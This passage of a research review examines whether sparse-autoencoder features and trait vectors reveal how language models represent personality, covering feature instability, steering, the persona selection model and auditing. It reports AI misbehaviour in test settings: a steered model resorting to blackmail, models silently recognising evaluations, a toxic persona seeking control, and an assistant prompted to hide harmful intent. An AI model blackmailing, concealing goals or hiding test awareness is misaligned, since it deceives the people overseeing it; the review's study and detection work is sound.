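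They trace this to a few enormous values that many models write into the residual stream at certain tokens, which then attract attention from other tokens. These *massive activations* are so large that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

A small example shows why this direction causes trouble. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $w$ a perpendicular one, both of length one, and let the activation be $10v$. One feature along $v$ can reconstruct it, but so can two features that point partly elsewhere:

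$$10v \;=\; 8.33\,(0.6v+0.8w)\;+\;8.33\,(0.6v-0.8w).$$

The two $w$ parts cancel. If a researcher removes the second feature, the remainder is $5v+6.67w$, which has a large $w$ part that was never in the activation. The model's predictions get worse, which makes the feature look important, but the damage comes from breaking the cancellation. Delisle and Tan confirmed that this causes most of the damage. When they removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the dominant direction, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested.

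The strengths in the example add up to 16.7 for the pair and 10 for the single feature, so a sparsity penalty on strengths favors the single feature. An SAE that only limits the number of active features lacks this bias. Adding a penalty to one such SAE raised the share of recurring features among GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%.

Massive activations also inflate the standard measure of reconstruction. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

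$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In GPT-2, where $w_1$ is 0.97, the true error is about 33 times the reported error. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance overall but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. One would expect most of the information about personality to be outside that direction.

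Subtracting the dominant component before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. For an existing SAE, dropping from the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction works about as well. Neither method makes the dictionary as a whole stable, since about half of all features recur with or without the dominant direction.

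Most of the personality studies are less exposed to this problem than one might expect from the numbers. The searches in GPT-4o and the four open models ranked features by changes in their activity, then tested them by steering rather than removal. Shu and colleagues selected emotion features by removing them, but they looked for effects specific to one emotion, which general damage would not usually produce. They also used Gemma and Llama, and the two Gemma models that Delisle and Tan tested did not have unstable top features. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the four open models with persona features, was among the worst affected, so its features are worth rechecking.

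### Random networks and random dictionaries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that several popular methods for interpreting neural networks produce plausible explanations even when the network's weights are random. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found regions that seemed to respond to emotion because their analysis, which was standard, tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

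Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Heap and others trained SAEs on untrained language models and still got features with plausible automatic labels. An untrained network still turns different words into different vectors, so its activations preserve much of the text's content. An SAE could therefore find a direction that responds to "grief", "mourning" and "funeral" even if the network had learned nothing about sadness. A good label shows that the feature responds to something in the text, but not that training taught the model to represent it.

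Another control keeps the trained model and randomises the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions stay frozen at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. When reconstructions from the frozen SAEs replaced the model's activations, its predictions were only modestly worse than with reconstructions from ordinary SAEs. In a test of how well five features can detect a concept, the frozen SAEs trailed ordinary ones by only 3% to 8%. SAEs whose directions could move slightly from their starting values matched fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them.

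These results weaken the evidence from reconstruction and detection scores more than the evidence from steering. An SAE has thousands of directions to choose from, so it can approximate most activations and pick up most distinctions. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that its directions are special. Steering, however, cannot make an untrained network write a coherent villain. Random directions are also a poor substitute for persona features in trained models, as the controls in Gemma, Llama and Qwen showed.

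### Comparison with simpler methods

In two studies from 2025, SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts or changing behaviour, though they might be expected to do unusually well if they found the model's own units. AxBench, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, compared ways of detecting concepts in text and steering Gemma 2 models towards them. Ordinary prompts steered best, and subtracting average activations, which is also how trait vectors are made, was among the best methods of detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse at recognising harmful requests than *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team made SAE research a lower priority as a result.

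These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SAEs as a tool for discovery, because each requires the researcher to know already which concept to look for and to have examples of it. AxBench also took its concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features, and a feature with the right label may have no effect on the relevant behaviour. Selecting features carefully narrows the gap, as it did for Shu and colleagues' emotion features and the trait features in DeepSeek's Llama model, but a trait vector was still much stronger for agreeableness.

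Some of the weakness may come from training SAEs on one token at a time, which rewards them for recording spelling and punctuation. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. Of 1,000 randomly sampled features, 34.8% represented a stable concept rather than a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. They also removed telltale words such as "wait" and tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a text switches from one plan to another. Features from the averaged activations detected 66% of cases, while those from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

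Averaging seems well suited to traits, because they show over whole passages. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, for example, stays active over long stretches. But averaging would be a problem in fiction and chat, where it would mix the traits of a cruel speaker with those of the victim who answers.

### Same label, different effect

The most direct test of a personality feature is in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of short, preliminary results. The researchers collected several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 that had similar example passages and promoted similar tokens. They then strengthened each one in a blackmail scenario like the one used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made it resort to blackmail.

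The difference lies in which later features each one connects to. Multiplying one feature's direction by the weights that lead to a later feature shows how strongly the first activates or suppresses the second. Anthropic's researchers ranked these connections, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together so that the ranking reflects what happens on real text. The effective desperation feature connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. This difference is hard to see in the passages that activate each feature, because people in desperate situations both act and talk about their situation.

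To test how much the connections help, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features to try to identify that one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing, it scored 0.457 with example passages alone, 0.381 with passages and connections, and 0.355 when it also saw the promoted tokens. Connections are informative, but a researcher still has to steer to find out what a feature does. The score with passages alone is more striking because it is close to guessing, and most feature labels are based only on such passages.

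Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also study features through weights, without using any text. They look at which tokens a feature promotes and call the feature semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualify, though the share depends on the threshold. To check that the weights predict real effects, they removed 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma and Llama and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger for the semantic feature than for a matched feature without a coherent group.

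The other three quarters aren't necessarily meaningless. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can influence which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how much later tokens attend to it, without promoting any recognisable word. A feature for a whole manner of speaking might well work like this. The conscientiousness feature in DeepSeek's model, which is active mostly on full stops, may be an example. If so, its example passages and promoted tokens would both be poor guides to its function.

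### Are neurons the better unit?

If SAE features are partly products of the tool, researchers could return to studying neurons, which are part of the network regardless of method. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and gave up on neurons too soon. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related finding from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

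Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The dead-salmon objection also applies to neuron labels, since they too are based on what activates a unit. Even if every neuron has a clear function, extraversion could still involve thousands of them. The essay does weaken one argument for SAEs, that researchers have no alternative because neurons are too tangled to interpret.

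### The case for SAEs as a source of hypotheses

The best defence of SAEs is that they suggest explanations nobody had thought to test. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in GPT-4o were not looking for sarcasm, yet six of the ten features they found concern it. The features that switch Gemma into immersive role-play are another example, because probably no one would have written contrasting prompts for them in advance.

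Steering can then confirm that a feature has an effect, regardless of its label. Adding the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o ask for unlimited control over everyone's lives, and would still do so if the feature were renamed "wartime transcripts".

The search carries the same risk as the salmon study, because the GPT-4o team tried 1,000 features and kept the ten best, and some of 1,000 noisy scores will be high by chance. The toxic persona feature is credible because of evidence that wasn't used to select it, such as its response to jailbreaks that describe a wicked character and to a model trained to cheat on code.

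Another limit of steering, which fresh data cannot remove, is that it can show that a direction has an effect but not that the model treats the direction as one unit. In the sarcasm example, adding the composite feature at strength 5 changes the activation by $(3,4)$, exactly as adding hostility at 3 and humour at 4 does, so the model would write the same sarcastic text either way. To show that the model uses the composite as a unit, researchers would have to find that later parts of the network respond to the mixture itself, and not to hostility and humour separately. Studies of connections could in principle provide this evidence, but they have not yet done so for any personality trait discussed here.

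### From dictionaries to descriptions

The largest interpretability teams have become less interested in complete dictionaries. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind, describes their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they can work on directly and measure progress on. Anthropic's team, which produced much of the research on SAEs, announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). After years of aiming to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, it now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

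One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and AI systems have broken into real computer systems, so investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one translation method, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It is designed much like an SAE, but uses a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. One copy of the language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the recovered activation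 as close as possible to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

A sentence can express relations that a list of features leaves out, such as who is angry at whom. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that features also take expertise to interpret. But natural language autoencoders are trained only to recover activations accurately, and nothing in the training directly requires their text to be true. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

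A description such as "the model is writing as a resentful employee" doesn't replace a feature in the study of personality, because it doesn't identify a component that researchers can look for in the base model or follow through training.

### Which claims about personality features hold up

Claims about the effects of directions hold up best. For example, adding feature #16410 made Gemma 3 write like a villain, and this remains true even if another SAE would have divided the same region differently. Evidence that a base model already distinguishes certain characters is also fairly safe if it rests on more than the words that activate a feature, since an untrained network can pass a test based on those words alone. The Assistant Axis meets this condition because steering with it changed what base models wrote.

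Claims about a particular feature are less secure until someone retrains the SAE and finds the feature again. This would be easy for Gemma and Llama, whose weights are public. If the feature doesn't recur, researchers could check whether the region around it recurs and, if so, attribute the trait to that region.

The 39 features for conscientiousness in DeepSeek's model, the three main sarcasm features in GPT-4o and the 21.3% of features that two personas share in Gemma-2-2B would probably all change with the size of the dictionary, and perhaps with the seed. Comparisons within a single dictionary are somewhat more reliable than these figures, because the same arbitrary divisions apply to both sides. The finding that Gemma's robot shares more of the Assistant's identity than Poppy does is therefore more believable than any exact number of shared features.

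SAEs provide even weaker evidence that a model lacks a trait. The dictionary might have no feature for the trait, a narrower feature might have absorbed it, or it might lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe or trait vector built for the trait is a better test of absence, although it can also miss a trait that the model represents in an unexpected form.

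## What the cases show together: how far traits are built from parts

The seven cases support different pieces of the claim that pretraining supplies the components of an assistant's personality.

| Models | Directions studied | From a base model? | Causal test | Evidence of pretraining origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE features for flattery, secrecy and other traits | No | Steering; removing active features | Features respond to ordinary human writing |
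| GPT-4o | SAE persona features | Yes | Steering towards and away | SAE trained on the base model |
| Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama, Qwen | SAE persona features | Not for Llama or Qwen | Steering towards and away | Web pages about villains activate them |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SAE features for the Big Five | No | Steering | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotion vectors | No | Steering of choices, cheating and blackmail | Similar activity in the base model |
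| Gemma, Llama and Qwen in assigned roles | Assistant Axis; SAE features | No | Steering; capping | The axis also steers base models |
| OLMo-3-7B | Trait vectors | Yes | Steering | Vectors from early pretraining steer the finished assistant |

There is less evidence that pretraining supplies the parts of traits than that it supplies some traits as a whole. The best evidence about where traits come from is for two kinds of trait vector, those from OLMo-3 and the Assistant Axis, but a trait vector is an average that isn't divided into parts. SAE features could be the parts, but GPT-4o is the only model in the table whose features clearly come from an SAE trained on a base model.

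### What it means for a trait to have parts

Composition, stated precisely, means that a trait vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$v \approx w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_n d_n .$$

Here $v$ is the trait vector, $d_i$ is the direction of an SAE feature and $w_i$ is its weight. The claim is informative only if a few features account for most of $v$, because a large dictionary can reproduce almost any vector.

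The best-known example is still the "evil" vector, which Chen and others broke down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories in 2025. Marks and colleagues add that these features also activate on pretraining text about the same topics, and take this as evidence that such vectors consist of concepts the model learned in pretraining. They don't give the features' weights or say how much of the vector the features account for.

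A vector can have parts like these even if no single character does. Suppose a manipulation feature is active at strength 2 in half the evil answers, an insult feature is active at strength 2 in the other half, and neither is active in the harmless answers. Subtracting the harmless average from the evil average gives a vector with one unit of each feature, although no answer contained both. The decomposition describes the mixture of examples, not how the model represents an evil character. Checking whether the features are active together within individual answers would help show which of the two a decomposition describes.

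Parts with negative weights are harder to detect. A vector for evil probably contains more hostility and less politeness, but an ordinary SAE's encoder can't give politeness a negative weight. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an SAE trained on steering vectors instead of activations. Its dictionary is small because a limited set of vectors should have few underlying parts. Its decoder has no constant term, so every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions. The weights still can't be negative, so this SAE would need a separate entry for rudeness.

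### Removing a part

Suppose a trait vector is $v = 0.8a + 0.6b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $a$ for manipulation and $b$ for insults. The squared length of $v$ is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Removing $a$ leaves $0.6b$, which has 36% of the original squared length.

The share of the behaviour that remains can differ from 36%. If later layers respond only to manipulation, the evil behaviour disappears, and if they respond only to insults, nothing changes. If they respond to both, the result depends on the strength of the steering. Suppose the log odds of a malicious answer are $-4 + 8r$, where $r$ is the amount of $v$ in the activation. Steering with $v$ at strength 1 raises the rate of malicious answers from 2% to 98%, and removing $a$ lowers it to 25%. At strength 2, the rate is almost 100%, and removing $a$ lowers it only to 85%.

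Real models also respond unevenly to steering strength. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each end of each Big Five trait and had GPT-4.1 mini score the steered answers from 0 to 100. The score for carelessness was 3 without steering, 84 at strength 1 and 96 at strength 2. For nervousness, the scores were 13, 46 and 97, so the second increase in strength had the larger effect.

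Feng and colleagues describe the effect of steering on a personality questionnaire as linear, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a sudden jump. The carelessness scores at steering strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2 correlate with strength at 0.93, even though a single step accounts for 81 points of the 95.5-point increase.

### Directions, effects and mechanisms

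"Traits are built from parts" can mean that directions add, that behavioural effects add, or that the model computes the trait from the parts.

The breakdown of "evil" into features is evidence that directions combine by addition. Valence and arousal alone can't reproduce the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though emotions may have more specific parts. The OLMo-3 study did not break its trait vectors into features, so it doesn't show whether they are built from parts.

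Several cases bear on whether the behavioural effects of features add up. Courtis and Hu steered the DeepSeek model with many features at once but did not report each one's contribution. The misaligned versions of GPT-4o behaved like mixtures of several features, but nobody has rebuilt such a mixture by steering. In Gemma, features for a tone worked in several characters, as one would expect of reusable parts. The most direct measurement comes from removing single features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it concerns one word in a story, not a trait.

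In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, three quite different persona features in Gemma 2 each caused misalignment when used alone, so the features look more like alternatives than parts. "Evil" may then be a category with several members rather than a sum of them, just as "vehicle" covers cars and boats.

Effects can also add on one scale and not on another. Suppose that each of two features raises the log odds of a malicious answer by 2, starting from −4. Either one alone raises the rate from 2% to 12%, and both together raise it to 50%. The effects add in log odds, but in percentage points the combined increase is 48, more than twice the sum of the two separate increases of 10. A researcher who looked only at percentages might conclude that the features interact.

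None of the seven cases shows that a model computes a trait from its parts, which steering alone can't establish.

### Adding and subtracting trait vectors

Researchers can test whether trait effects add by combining whole trait vectors, which doesn't require an SAE. When Feng and colleagues added the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors, the model scored higher on both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

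They also held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate one from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85 to 98, while extraversion rose only from 84 to 86. The two effects were nearly independent, but this is only one pair of traits, and the model was already so agreeable that its score had little room to increase. The result contrasts with the interference that Bhandari and colleagues found among the Big Five.

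The angles and lengths of trait vectors explain some of the failures. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic ones. If two vectors have length one and similarity $c$, adding them pushes the activation by $1+c$ along each. Concise and expert therefore partly cancel, with a push of 0.55, while casual and empathetic reinforce each other, with a push of 1.46. Longer vectors can also dominate a sum, and *ORBIT* found that the dominant trait changed from layer to layer.

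*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this into a theorem. It adds one trait vector at full strength and a second at strength $\lambda$. In the simplified picture above, the pushes along the two directions are

$$1+\lambda c \qquad\text{and}\qquad c+\lambda .$$

If each trait needs a push of at least 1 and $c$ is zero or positive, any $\lambda$ of at least $1-c$ is enough. If $c$ is negative, the first trait needs $\lambda \le 0$ and the second needs $\lambda > 1$, so no value works. The theorem establishes a version of this under its own assumptions about how activations express traits, but it holds the first vector's strength fixed. In the concise and expert example, raising both strengths to about 1.8 would restore a full push along each direction but would also increase the risk of incoherent text.

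Studies of more than two vectors disagree about how well addition works. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors for an answer's language, its conciseness and jailbreaking works reliably once each vector has the right layer and strength. The closer the vectors were to perpendicular, the better they combined.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had less success with 36 writing preferences, such as sarcasm, rhyme and formal tone. They compared several ways of combining vectors in small Qwen and Llama models. With two vectors, the average score for expressing a trait was 16 to 40 points out of 100 lower than with one. With four, most methods left little or no sign of the traits. Making the vectors perpendicular did not prevent the loss.

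Part of the loss comes from methods that average the vectors, since each of four vectors then gets only a quarter of the weight. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the overall strength as vectors are added, but the methods that kept each vector at full strength produced incoherent text. The traits are also writing styles, and some, such as rhyme, affect only a few words in each line, so the results may not carry over to personality. They do show that vectors that work individually can't always be combined.

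Researchers can also do arithmetic on a model's weights. *Personality Vector* (2025) obtains its vectors from fine-tuning and merges them into a model. Subtracting a vector for a high level of a trait lowered the model's questionnaire score for that trait, and subtracting one for a low level raised it. But the answers also began to include disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. The vectors shared a broad component for conversation and emotional expression, so subtracting any of them also removed some general conversational ability. A trait vector in activations can also include extra content, so subtracting it may have effects unrelated to the trait.

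### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including those of AI systems, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter introduction, *The persona selection model*, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

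Neither statement requires traits to have parts. A model could learn thousands of complete characters and select one, or learn a few hundred traits and assemble characters from them. Evidence for the persona selection model is therefore not necessarily evidence for composition.

The argument that post-training reuses a conceptual vocabulary from pretraining connects the two ideas. Besides the evidence from SAEs, Marks and colleagues argue that we should expect this reuse because it is an easy way to fit the training data. Post-training rewards answers that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give, and a base model can already simulate such people. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones for arms, wings and flippers instead of producing a new limb each time.

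*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also supports this, reporting that classifiers detect emotion as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of post-trained ones. Post-training rearranged representations that already existed in the base models.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that having the vocabulary is not enough. The researchers added text about the values they wanted an assistant to have from the start of pretraining. After pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training that tied the values to the assistant persona. The base models in *Alignment Pretraining* differed much more, so how much post-training has to add probably depends on the pretraining text and the test.

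The evidence for reuse may also be biased, because, as Marks and colleagues caution, features from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret. The search methods make this worse, because researchers often identify a feature by reading the web text that activates it, and a feature specific to the Assistant may activate on very little of that text.

Reuse may also become less complete as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues cite mixed results on how much models can learn in post-training. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

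### Agency outside any persona

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does, and they describe a range of views. On the *operating system* view, the network is only a simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate view is that post-training adds a simple *router*, which switches between personas in whatever way training rewarded. They also consider whether another human-like persona is playing the Assistant, or whether the model is writing a story in which a helpful assistant eventually goes bad.

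An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't in its voice. A user's message says a coin flip will decide between a probability problem about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, then breaks off before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so post-training also changed how the model continues the user's text. Marks and colleagues think several of the views can explain this. For example, the network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters.

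They also describe how a model could deceive users without any dishonest persona. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so a feature for lying might stay inactive even though the system as a whole misleads the user.

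### Objections

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for current systems but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. Pretraining data contains no text by a superintelligent AI, so reinforcement learning would have to build abilities that no persona in the data has. This training would also differ greatly from how people learn and develop their values. The resulting system might still call itself Claude, but there would be little reason to expect it to have the values a person would have after becoming equally capable.

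In the discussion of the post, the author further argued that when a model produces several chains of reasoning, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the best ones. Mechanisms that imitate people contribute most to reasoning at a human level, so training beyond that level should favor newer mechanisms. One reader replied that the same training would also strengthen human traits such as diligence and focus, and that new mechanisms for mathematics or programming make a model better at reasoning but don't give it goals, which would still come mostly from pretraining. Another pointed to benevolent superintelligences in fiction. The author answered that the lines a novelist writes for a superintelligence are only as intelligent as the novelist.

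The two sides mostly disagree about what happens to old features as new ones develop. Researchers could measure this by tracking trait features through a long run of reinforcement learning and checking whether removing them has less and less effect on the model's choices.

A second objection is that the persona selection model can explain too much after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. If fine-tuning on insecure code had produced a well-meaning but incompetent assistant, persona selection could have explained that too. The examples in the original experiment are somewhat stronger evidence of malice than this suggests, because the answers contain unrequested security holes and don't mention them. But the theory would be more convincing if its supporters published predictions before running experiments.

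The third objection comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, which argues that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play characters as well as changing which one it plays. The effect extends beyond insecure code. In two Qwen models, training on bad medical, financial or sports advice increased the spread between characters' average answers by 4% to 16%, while good medical advice reduced it. Several increases are small compared with their margins of error, but the spread rose more where misalignment was worse. If fine-tuning only selected a persona from an intact collection, the other characters should stay much the same.

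### Predicting what training will change

If traits share parts, strengthening one trait should also change others that contain the same parts. For example, training a model to write insults should affect sarcasm more than anxiety if sarcasm contains hostility and anxiety doesn't. A developer could predict these side effects before training by comparing the traits' features.

The persona selection model instead bases its predictions on what kind of character would write the training answers. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Bird names and the number of states have no obvious part in common, but a Victorian writer would plausibly use the old names and give that number.

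When the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code, training on essentially the same answers no longer causes broad misalignment. Developers call adding such a request *inoculation prompting*. The answers contain the same security holes in both cases, so a forecast has to include what the conversation implies about the writer's motives as well as what the answers contain.

There is some evidence that changes from training break down into separate contributions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares the effects of assigned personas before and after a stage of training. Training could make a model more responsive to personas in general but less responsive to one attribute. Predictions on new questions were better when the change could differ by attribute and task than when every effect was assumed to change by the same factor. In the five comparisons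 that supported this finding, a statistical model that added one term for the attribute and one for the task achieved most of the improvement. These attributes are properties of the assigned persona and not internal features, but the result shows that changes from training can be fairly regular.

### Auditing an assistant

Auditing would be easier if traits were built from shared parts. An auditor can't list every bad character a model might play, but might be able to monitor a few hundred features that such characters share. The persona selection model gives a related reason for optimism: if dangerous behaviour comes from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, auditors can collect human writing that shows these traits and build detectors from it.

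Monitoring each feature separately could still miss a problem. In the log-odds example, two features that each produced malicious answers 12% of the time produced them 50% of the time together. An alarm with a threshold too high to go off for either feature alone might not go off for both together, so auditors would also have to test combinations.

A vector's label also doesn't reliably predict its side effects. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with harmful requests, and 25.3% succeeded without steering. Steering the model to be more inventive raised this to 29.8%, while steering it to be more nervous lowered it to 21.1%. The vector for self-interest, which sounds more dangerous, raised it only to 25.9%, probably because it had little effect on the model's behaviour at that strength.

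*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested an audit method that doesn't require finding features. Amram gave a small OLMo assistant a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest because it had no opportunity to cause harm. The assistant then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after getting too much change in a shop. Filters removed any answer that looked harmful or unusual.

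Amram then gave each answer to the base model twice, once after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to do harm and once after a neutral description. The score for an answer $x$ to a question $q$ is

$$\Lambda(x)=\log P(x\mid \text{harmful description}, q)-\log P(x\mid \text{neutral description}, q).$$

A positive score means the answer is more probable from the secretly harmful assistant. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. A set from the assistant with the hidden instruction scored higher than a set from the ordinary assistant 94% of the time. When the assistant model itself judged which instruction had produced the answers, the figure was 36%, which is worse than guessing. A base model from the Qwen family could also detect the difference in OLMo's answers.

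This is good evidence for reuse, because the base model could not recognise the effect of a harmful intention if post-training had created that effect. It isn't evidence for composition, since the method treats the character as a whole. The method is also limited as an audit, because the auditor has to guess the intention in advance, and the intention tested here came from a prompt, whereas a real hidden goal would more likely come from training. When the assistant wrote number sequences instead of advice, the base model could not distinguish a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to be the user's friend.

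### Evidence that would count against composition

One way to test the claim that directions add is to take the features that reconstruct a trait vector extracted from one set of examples and use them to reconstruct a vector for the same trait extracted from new examples. If they did no better than random directions, the claim would be in doubt, because the features would reflect the examples rather than the trait. The evil vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from descriptions, dialogue and stories would suit this test, because they pointed in different directions but mostly worked on each other's kind of text. If the claim is right, the three vectors might share a few features that produce most of their effect.

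To test whether the supposed parts explain a trait vector's effect on behaviour, researchers could subtract them from the vector, scale the remainder back to the original length, and steer with it. If the remainder made a model just as evil as the full vector does, the parts would not explain much. Researchers could also steer with the parts alone, in the right proportions, and check whether the model behaves as it does under the full vector. Randomly chosen features would serve as a control in both tests.

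The order in which features form is another test of whether traits are built from parts. The evil vector in OLMo-3 reached its full effect within about 12 billion tokens. If features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories appear only later in pretraining, the model can't have built its early version of "evil" from them. It may instead have started with a crude distinction between cruel and kind people and divided it up afterwards, much as a larger SAE splits one feature into several. A crosscoder trained on OLMo's published checkpoints could show whether the narrower features or the broad distinction formed first.
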